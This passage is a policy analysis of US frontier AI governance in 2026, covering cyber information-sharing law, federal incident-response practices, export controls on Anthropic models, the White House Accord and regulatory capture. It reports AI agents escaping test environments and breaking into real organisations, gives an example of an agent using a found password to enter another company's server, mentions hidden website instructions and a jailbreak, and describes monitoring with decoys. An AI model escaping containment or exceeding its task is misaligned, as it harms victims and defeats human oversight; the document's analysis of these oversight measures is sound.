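In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other and with the government. Courts must dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules, which include removing personal information not directly related to the threat. An antitrust exemption lets competitors exchange this information for cybersecurity purposes, but they still can't use the exchange to fix prices or divide up a market.

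The Act covers some of the information shared through the Frontier Model Forum more clearly than the rest. An attacker's internet address is a typical threat indicator. A jailbreak may also qualify, because the definition includes methods of defeating a security control, but Congress wrote that definition years before chatbots had safeguards. Information about a model's ability to help design a pathogen almost certainly doesn't qualify, so the Act is least likely to protect the most sensitive reports. The Forum says that its own legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law, but a private agreement among members can't stop an outsider from suing them.

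The Act is also temporary. Congress let it lapse during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*), and *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports a second lapse. In September 2026, a stopgap funding law moved the Act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*), so in early December it was still in force but due to expire within days.

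The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the cyber information-sharing law through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations support the extension, but that the Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill after a procedural vote failed in July. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Short extensions weaken the law's protection because a company planning a sharing programme for next year doesn't know whether the law will still apply.

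Boehm claims that participation under the Act "steadily collapsed" after 2015. The best official evidence comes from audits of Automated Indicator Sharing, a free CISA system through which participants' computers exchange threat indicators. In a 2024 report, the Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security found that participation had peaked in 2020 and then declined. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of indicators shared fell by more than 90%, partly because a federal agency stopped supplying them.

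Boehm is therefore right that sharing through this system collapsed, but wrong that the decline was steady, because sharing peaked about five years after the Act. The audit only partly supports his explanation that voluntary sharing fails without a mandate, since one government agency's departure can't show how companies respond to liability protection. The figures also leave out sharing between companies, directly or through an ISAC, which the Act protects too. A mixed record like this one would be expected from the example of the two firms, because legal protection makes sharing less risky but gives a company that doesn't share no reason to start.

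### The October 2026 incident practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which covers incidents in which an AI system does something its operator didn't tell it to do. It followed a summer in which several developers' agents escaped from test environments and broke into real organisations (Johnson, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026). The guidance contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It refers to AI as "super intelligence" (SI) because a recent executive order told agencies to use that term.

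The practices cover five stages:

| Stage | Practices | Examples of what the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Staff and organisational readiness | Give agents only the access they need; hold drills; bring in independent auditors |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Testing and securing the monitors | Place decoys that reveal an agent outside its permitted area; keep agents away from the logs |
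| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence<br>6. Stopping the activity | Preserve model weights and records of the agent's reasoning; pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Checking containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Informing the public | Send victims a timeline and transcripts; report near-misses |

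The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on its task or human oversight. For example, it is a control incident if an operator tells an agent to test one website, and the agent finds a password and uses it to enter another company's server. It would probably not be one if an attacker had hidden an instruction on the website telling the agent to do this, because the agencies treat actions that follow an attacker's instructions as instructed. The victim suffers the same break-in in both cases, so the developer may have to study the agent's records to tell which occurred. This is one reason the agencies want those records preserved.

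The agencies first ask organisations to meet any legal duties to notify government, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that organisations should then voluntarily share AI-specific information about incidents and near-misses with CAISSI (formerly CAISI) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, and on any system it broke into. CISA had already published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI cybersecurity incidents, but a control incident need not involve a cyberattack, since an agent could also cause one by making an unauthorised payment.

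The legal duties may not cover many of these cases. A 2022 law will require critical infrastructure organisations to report cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but only once CISA issues its final rules. Infosecurity's *US* reported in September that the agency had missed a deadline in October 2025 and a target in May 2026. Even under final rules, if a developer's agent broke into a hospital, the hospital might have to report the attack while the developer would not. This makes the voluntary part of practice 9 more important.

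The guidance does little to change the incentives in the two-firm example. An agency can't grant immunity from lawsuits by publishing advice, and a developer that stays silent loses nothing under a voluntary scheme. Following the advice could increase a developer's legal risk, because preserved transcripts may become evidence in court. National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't address legal privilege (the right to keep some communications with lawyers confidential) and advises companies to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate. That would protect the company, but rivals and officials could learn less. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims exposed. The agencies do ask developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including organisations it used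 only to reach its target, but the guidance gives victims no way to enforce that request.

Industry had at least two opportunities to comment while NIST was working on the subject. In May, more than 400 participants from government, companies, universities and other groups attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum presented slides there on its sharing scheme and on how sharing differs from reporting. Later, members of Task Group 8 in NIST's AI consortium gave feedback on the practices, ExecutiveGov reports. The group deals with agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes it as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks. The practices are intended for almost exactly the same organisations.

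It is unclear which companies took part in the group, what they asked for and whether the agencies changed the text in response. Developers know the most about how their agents fail, so leaving them out would probably have produced worse advice. Publishing the comments alongside the draft would have let outsiders tell technical corrections from requests to weaken the guidance. NIST plans more work on AI incident sharing, including a permanent "community of interest" that would help identify gaps and shape future guidance.

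## When a voluntary programme works as a requirement

One test of whether a programme is voluntary is whether a developer can refuse to take part without penalty. A developer loses nothing under the guidance by ignoring the October incident practices, but it may be in a weaker position if it refuses to show officials an unreleased model or to delay a launch when they ask.

A company is penalised for staying out of the EO 14409 framework if officials respond by making it worse off than if the framework had never existed, for instance by blocking a release or cancelling a contract it already holds. Missing out on a benefit the framework might have offered, such as a useful second opinion on its model, does not count as a penalty.

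Even an uncertain penalty can change a company's decision. Suppose a government review would cost a developer $20 million in delay, and an order to withdraw its model would cost $400 million. If refusing the review raises the chance of such an order by more than 5 percentage points, the developer saves money on average by agreeing. Officials wouldn't need to make a threat if developers remembered what had happened to another company.

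### What Section 3(c) rules out

On paper, the framework is voluntary. Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause was not in the draft that Trump declined to sign in May, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead* (2026). An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said that Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the clause, and that David Sacks had kept the framework voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory.

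The clause applies only to "this section", meaning Section 3, and only keeps that section from creating a new power. It doesn't stop an agency from using powers that Congress has already given it, and Section 5 of the order explicitly leaves every department's existing legal authority untouched. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model without contradicting the order, and it did so ten days after Trump signed it.

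### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5, its most advanced model, and Fable 5, a version of it with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

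Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce sends to tell one company privately that it now needs an export licence for certain transactions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Unlike those letters, which concerned particular buyers, Lutnick's covered every foreign national.

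The government gave its reasons for the export controls piecemeal. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence services would use the models, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that gave Fable the capabilities of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found the workaround.

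Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reports. Asked if BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of CAISI, elsewhere in the department. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the letter, and said they didn't need to.

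Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that if the government withdrew every model with a weakness of this kind, developers could hardly release anything.

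The two sides disagree about whether the jailbreak unlocked all of Mythos's cyber skills or only a few that were available elsewhere. If the government is right, anyone who knew the jailbreak could turn a public product into a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Public statements don't settle the question. A CAISI report might have, but CAISI stopped publishing its findings that summer.

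### How the controls ended

Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for its current and future models, according to a letter from Lutnick quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick also wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The commitment on future models matters most, because Anthropic made it while it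 still needed the government's permission to sell its best product. Its later cooperation is therefore poor evidence that developers take part freely.

The legal basis for the controls is uncertain. Lutnick relied on a provision for emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a regulation about military-intelligence users. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new claims in the letter: that the model itself, rather than its weights or source code, is a controlled item, and that using the model over the internet is an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless the provider also hands over technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think BIS lacks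 that power now.

Commerce could answer that foreign companies can copy a model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because, under the rules for ordinary software, giving a foreign national in the United States a compiled program doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

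No court is known to have ruled on the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. The government can now argue that there is nothing left for the court to decide. If it succeeds, Commerce could send another developer a similar letter while the same legal doubts remain unresolved.

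### Whether the controls punished a refusal

The case shows that a developer can cooperate with testing and still lose its product. Anthropic faced severe controls even though it had not refused to take part in anything. Agencies would not finish the EO 14409 framework until August, and in the weeks before the launch Anthropic had let the US government and the UK AI Security Institute test Fable's safeguards.

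The best evidence of a penalty for refusing comes from a budget hearing in July, where Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the pathway in the June order. His remark is weaker evidence than a written policy, but he runs the bureau responsible for the controls, and he publicly linked their use to staying out of the framework, so a developer that believes him cannot refuse without risking a penalty.

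### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

The limited preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June, two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. According to Gold, officials requested the restriction because of the model's advanced capabilities. Altman called it "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned open access for that day. The Center for American Progress quotes an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". OpenAI launched the model more widely the next day.

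No official is known to have threatened OpenAI, and the company had other reasons to agree. It wrote that it was working with the administration on the framework under EO 14409 and on a "repeatable process" for future releases, and a company that wants a say in that process has good reason to be helpful. But OpenAI knew that Commerce had just forced a competitor to switch off its two newest models. Gold reports that OpenAI objected at the time to this kind of government access process becoming the long-term default. Altman said on X that he didn't object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

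Whether the request passes the test depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had launched on schedule. No major American developer is publicly known to have refused such a request and gone ahead, so there is no known case to compare it with.

### The argument that this is licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only" and that the administration has created a de facto licensing system. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing and rests its case on all of them together. The argument has four premises:

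1. The government can stop a company from offering a model.
2. Developers expect the government to use this power against a company that refuses its requests.
3. In practice, officials decide when a model can launch and who gets it first.
4. If a company needs officials' consent to release a product, it needs a licence, whatever the consent is called.

The export controls are strong evidence for the first premise, despite the legal doubts. A company that receives such a letter has to obey it at once and can only challenge it later. By the time a court rules, the model may be out of date.

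Kessler's remark and the timing of OpenAI's preview support the second premise. The Center for American Progress adds that the administration had been fighting Anthropic since February, when the Department of War began trying to designate the company a supply chain risk. If officials were singling out Anthropic because of that dispute, a developer on better terms with them might have less to fear, but it might also conclude that it needs to stay on good terms.

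The third premise fits the events of June and July well, when Lutnick "approved" Fable 5 and OpenAI waited for approval. But these cases involve two companies within one month, before the framework was complete. Google and OpenAI have since said that the government received models before release, but neither company's public remarks show that it needed permission to launch them.

The fourth premise blurs the difference between a licensing system, under which a company needs official approval before it can sell, and the American arrangements, under which it may sell unless officials object. A small developer that has never heard from the government can release a model tomorrow, which it could not do if it needed a licence. The difference may be small for the few companies that officials watch closely.

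Defenders of the administration can reply that the export controls had nothing to do with the framework. Commerce relied on a 2018 statute and would have had the same power if Trump had never signed EO 14409. It may also have been responding to a specific danger, a jailbreak in a product already on sale. Product safety regulators can order recalls without licensing every product. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

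This is a good reply to the claim that the framework is a licensing system. It doesn't answer the narrower claim that developers can't safely refuse to take part, because Kessler himself linked the export controls to the framework. On the public evidence, "licensing" is too strong a word for what happened in June and July, but the administration's statements make it hard to call the framework fully voluntary.

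### The case for compulsory testing

Other critics think the government has too little power over developers. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, published by Just Security, argues that pre-release cyber testing should be mandatory because a voluntary scheme can't bind "the developer who would rather not be bound". Reckless developers can ignore it, and even cooperative ones can change their minds. The article accepts that officials can't test AI models the way they test drugs, since a model's behaviour depends on how people use it and what it is connected to. But it treats cybersecurity as an exception, because testing whether a model exploits a given flaw gives a yes-or-no result.

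That is true of a single attempt on a single flaw. A legal threshold would also need a token budget, a number of runs and a required number of successes, and each choice can change which models are covered. A law could still require testing, but it would have to set these details or specify who sets them. A US law also could not easily make a Chinese company submit a model before publishing its weights from China.

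The two complaints can both be true. Informal pressure works best on large American companies that sell to the government or depend on its approval, and those companies were mostly cooperating already. Other developers feel less pressure. Companies that give in lack the protections of a proper licensing law, such as published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal.

Several participants in this debate therefore want Congress to act. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported a power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Steidler, in *Beware of Today’s Executive Order on AI Vanishing Without Legislation*, warns that without a statute some developers will skirt the framework and a later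 president may revoke it. He reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, agreed in July that CAISI's budget should rise to $100 million a year. Compulsory testing would probably need a budget of about that size.

### How voluntary practice becomes a duty

A practice can also become hard to refuse even when officials apply no pressure. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". This can happen through contracts, negligence cases, insurance and legislation.

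The government buys a great deal of software, and it can make a voluntary practice a condition of sale. In 2015 NIST published Special Publication 800-171, non-binding guidance on protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers. Defence contracts soon required suppliers that handled such information to follow it by the end of 2017. A federal contract could similarly require an AI developer to submit its models to CAISI. A company could still refuse by giving up the contract, and would lose little revenue if it had few government customers. Contract terms can also influence buyers outside the government. Ropes & Gray gives the example of California's certification rules for AI vendors, which apply only to companies that sell to the state but may change what other buyers expect.

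In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and other companies' practices are evidence of what is reasonable. If five of six leading developers let outsiders test their models before release, someone harmed by the sixth company's model could cite the other five as evidence that the sixth was careless. But common practice doesn't settle the question. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and few tugs at the time had them. The court still held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

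The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later proposed a formula. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

Suppose outside testing costs $2 million and would cut the chance of a $500 million disaster from 3% to 2%. P is the one percentage point that testing removes, so testing reduces the expected loss by $5 million. Skipping it would be negligent under the formula, even if no competitor did such testing. Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, and neither P nor L is easy to estimate for frontier AI. A plaintiff would also have to prove that testing would have prevented the harm.

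Insurers can act sooner than courts because they set their conditions before anything goes wrong. Many cyber insurers ask whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. Travelers claimed that the company had wrongly stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, and the company agreed to give up the policy. An insurer could ask an AI developer about outside testing in the same way. The richest developers may be able to go without insurance, so insurers' conditions probably matter more for smaller developers and for businesses that use AI models.

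A legislature can refer to a published standard instead of writing its own technical rules. The law may require companies to follow the standard, or it may reward those that do.

### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework took several of these routes. In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to develop a voluntary framework for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure. NIST held public workshops, asked for comments on a draft, and published the first version a year later. It organised security work under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An organisation used it to describe its current practices, set a target, and plan how to close the gap, but the framework had no pass mark. In December 2014 Congress passed a law that gave NIST a continuing role in developing such standards and described them as voluntary.

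President Trump made the framework compulsory for federal agencies in May 2017, about three years after its publication. Executive Order 13800 told the head of every agency to use the framework to manage cyber risk. Agencies had 90 days to send the Department of Homeland Security and the White House budget office a risk report that included a plan for carrying out the framework. Private companies remained free to ignore it. Agencies did not have to reach any particular level of security, because the framework didn't set one.

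The 2017 order required agencies to use the framework "or any successor document", so NIST could change the requirement by publishing a new version, without a new order from the president. It did so in 2024, when version 2.0 added a sixth function, govern. Referring to a standard in this way keeps the law up to date, but it also gives whoever revises the standard some power to change the law.

A 2018 Ohio law rewards businesses that follow the framework by giving them a defence if they are sued over a data breach. To qualify, a business's security programme must reasonably conform to NIST's framework or another that the law recognises. When NIST revises its framework, the business has a year to catch up. The legislature stated that it was not creating a minimum standard. A company can ignore the framework without breaking the law, but it has one defence fewer in court than a competitor that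 follows it.

The case is only a partial precedent for EO 14409. Agencies, courts and legislatures could use NIST's framework because anyone could read it. A jury can't compare a developer's conduct with an unpublished framework, an insurer can't put a classified threshold in a questionnaire, and a state can't easily tell companies to follow a document it has not seen. Secrecy blocks most of these routes, though the federal government could still write participation into its contracts or pressure developers privately. CAISI's public guidance on benchmarks and the October incident practices are much better candidates to follow the path of NIST's framework.

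### California, New York and Illinois

State AI laws have begun to give voluntary standards legal effect. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices. The act doesn't say which standards to use, but a developer must follow the framework it has published, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that wrote that it tests every model in line with NIST guidance and then skipped the tests could be liable, even though the act didn't require it to use that guidance.

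The act's provision on incident reports comes closer to turning federal guidance into law. Developers normally have to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. As an alternative, the office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the act's. A developer that chooses the alternative violates the California act if it fails to meet those standards. The October incident practices might qualify, but the office would first have to find their reporting standards strict enough. Even then, developers could keep using the ordinary California procedure.

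New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Since amendments in early 2026, it has largely followed California's approach, which requires developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but New York gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Because New York, like California, enforces commitments that developers mostly write themselves, a company that wants to limit its legal risk has a reason to promise less.

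Illinois requires safety audits, and California has passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Auditors need criteria, and where a law leaves these open, published standards are the obvious source. Auditors could then give a voluntary standard practical force even if the statute never named it.

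Texas's 2025 AI law refers to voluntary guidance more directly than any of these. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI. Ohio takes a similar approach to cybersecurity. None of these provisions depends on whether a developer took part in testing under EO 14409.

### The White House Accord

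Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement, on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

They agreed to four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures the company fixes any problems. The signatories also promised to meet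 regularly to set standards and best practices. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage in which they accepted that lawmakers or regulators might one day have good reason to make the four layers compulsory.

The Accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". It is more clearly voluntary than the framework. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD attended the White House meeting and didn't sign, and there is no public evidence that any of their companies suffered for not signing.

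Members of the administration's task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Part of the Accord | What the companies agreed to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting the controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
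| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire an auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim to" have the committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates give outsiders something to check. By early January they should be able to ask each company who its auditor is, although the White House statement doesn't oblige it to answer. The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards have to be in place, which is awkward. Without a common testing method, six auditors could also start with six different ideas of what they are checking. The Accord has deadlines, but Political Wire, quoting Semafor, describes it as "nonbinding".

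The promises could still become legally enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has used this power for years against firms that broke their published privacy promises. A company that announced an independent audit and never commissioned one might face a similar case. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four officials leading the task force, so he will know what the companies have promised. A promise to "aim to" hold a meeting would be much harder to enforce than a promise to hire an auditor by a certain date.

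Congress could also write the commitments into law. Crowell & Moring note that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, contains many of the same elements, including internal risk management and third-party evaluation. The companies' meetings to set standards also carry a legal risk, because competitors can break antitrust law by agreeing on how to run their businesses. Plaintiffs have already sued AI developers over alleged coordination to slow the pace of development.

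## Whether taking part gives developers influence over the standards

Voluntary standards can end up in contracts, court cases and state laws, so it matters who writes them. Many critics of the American arrangements think the AI companies do, but they may mean access, influence or regulatory capture. A company has access if it can see a draft, attend a meeting or talk to the officials in charge. It has influence if a rule turns out differently because of something the company said or did. Regulatory capture occurs when rule-making is steered away from the public interest towards that of the regulated industry.

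Companies can have access without influence, for instance when officials brief them on a text that is already final. Influence can also improve a standard, as when a developer points out that a benchmark task is impossible to solve and officials remove it.

### What counts as capture

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, argues that industries usually seek out regulation and get it designed for their own benefit. According to Stigler, they mainly want subsidies, barriers to new competitors, control over substitute and complementary products, and help with fixing prices. They often succeed because they care much more about the result than do the people who pay for it. Suppose a rule moves $600 million a year from 120 million households to six companies. Each company gains $100 million and each household loses $5. A company could spend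 $10 million lobbying for the rule and still profit, while few households would take a day to fight it over $5.

Stigler's theory suggests that large AI developers would lobby for rules that keep out rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) disputes this, arguing that technology companies have seldom sought such barriers in recent decades, although they have often used existing rules to their advantage. Specialists in AI policy also seem more worried about rules that are too weak. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and co-authors interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Their main concern was that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of the experts said industry could gain influence through agenda-setting,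 which means shaping which problems officials work on, and thirteen mentioned direct advocacy.

Agenda-setting fits the origins of EO 14409 well, because the order focuses on the cyber risks that Anthropic had publicised. But the interviews only record what experts believe, so they can't show that a company changed a particular rule.

Definitions of capture vary a lot. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses one from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who describes capture as the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any form. That would include almost any successful lobbying. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a book they edited. Anyone who claims capture has to:

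- state what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute
- show that the rule moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted
- show that the industry intended this and did something that could plausibly have caused it

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation at all. Under weak capture, the regulation still helps the public, but less than it would have without the industry's influence.

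### The argument in four premises

The argument that participants shape the American standards has four premises:

1. The government depends on developers for models, expertise and computing power.
2. Developers that take part see and discuss drafts before anyone else does.
3. These developers share an interest in certain rules.
4. Officials adopt what the developers propose.

If all four are true, taking part brings influence. A critic who wants to show capture must also show that the public loses.

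### What the government needs from developers

The government needs developers to provide their models, because EO 14409 gives agencies no way to demand them. It also needs developers' knowledge, especially at CAISI, which has a small staff and limited computing power. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies for answers, and that those companies have a stake in what the answers are.

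The best-documented example is at the Pentagon. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that reporters obtained through a lawsuit. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, now the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototype AI tools. The companies also agreed to inform the department's strategy on frontier AI, comment on its plans for adopting the technology, take part in simulated crises, and forecast the risks of future models, including their own. In return they could receive briefings on military missions and threats, and benchmark datasets for military uses. A February 2026 amendment provided for OpenAI engineers to work inside the armed forces.

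Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She thinks the companies' forecasts have offered little evidence and favoured risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. She wants officials to rely on independent assessments instead.

The contracts are strong evidence of access to the department that includes the NSA, but weak evidence of influence over the cyber threshold. They name the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, not the NSA, and the companies signed them almost a year before EO 14409. Nothing in the released pages, many of them heavily redacted, connects the companies' advice to the classified benchmark. The NSA also has its own hackers, so it may need less help writing cyber tests than CAISI does.

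Developers depend on the government too. When Anthropic refused to let the military use its models on classified networks without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred it from government use. A federal judge overturned the decision in August 2026. By then the Defense Department had reached follow-up agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. The first premise is therefore true, but a government that can take away a company's contracts doesn't have to accept that company's advice.

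### Who saw the drafts

On 19 May, two days before Trump was due to sign the order, the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies on it. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI, a start-up that builds open-weight models, attended along with cloud providers, chip companies, security firms and banks. That evening the White House shared a draft with the private sector, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites *Politico*. *White House Postpones Executive Order On A.I* (Gold and Holmes) also cites two unnamed sources who described OpenAI and Anthropic as engaging with the White House on the order.

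Reports conflict on how involved developers were in drafting the testing framework. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. But Semafor's sources said on the morning of the August briefing that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both accounts could be right if the companies commented on an early outline and officials then wrote the rest without them.

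It is also unclear whether the companies could still change the framework at the briefing. Five sources told Schwartz and Palazzolo that the White House would present the completed version (*White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework*), but Forlini described the text as the "current draft". The White House had confirmed the day before that the framework was finished, so the first description is more likely. If it is correct, the briefing gave companies access but little chance to influence the text.

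| Date | What companies reportedly saw | Who reportedly took part |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | The plan for the order, and later that day a draft | OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI, cloud providers, chip and security companies, and banks |
| Before 4 August | A draft of the testing framework | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Axios; Semafor's sources said they had not seen the details |
| 4 August | The framework, either complete or in draft | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and an unknown number of others |

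Reports disagree about how many companies attended the August event. Forlini's sources mentioned "a variety of smaller companies", while Nolan's source counted only a handful in the room when officials discussed the framework. Some of the smaller companies may have attended only other parts of the event. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complained that outsiders have "no visibility" into which companies and organisations are shaping the framework.

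The second premise is well supported for the order and plausible for the framework. No public evidence shows that any developer saw or discussed the classified benchmark while agencies were writing it.

### Whether the companies want the same rules

The companies disagreed about whether there should be an order. SiliconANGLE, again citing *Politico*, reports that OpenAI supported the May draft that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks campaigned against. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that compete with OpenAI. Sacks is a venture capitalist and former official, not a developer, so it is hard to say whose interests he represented.

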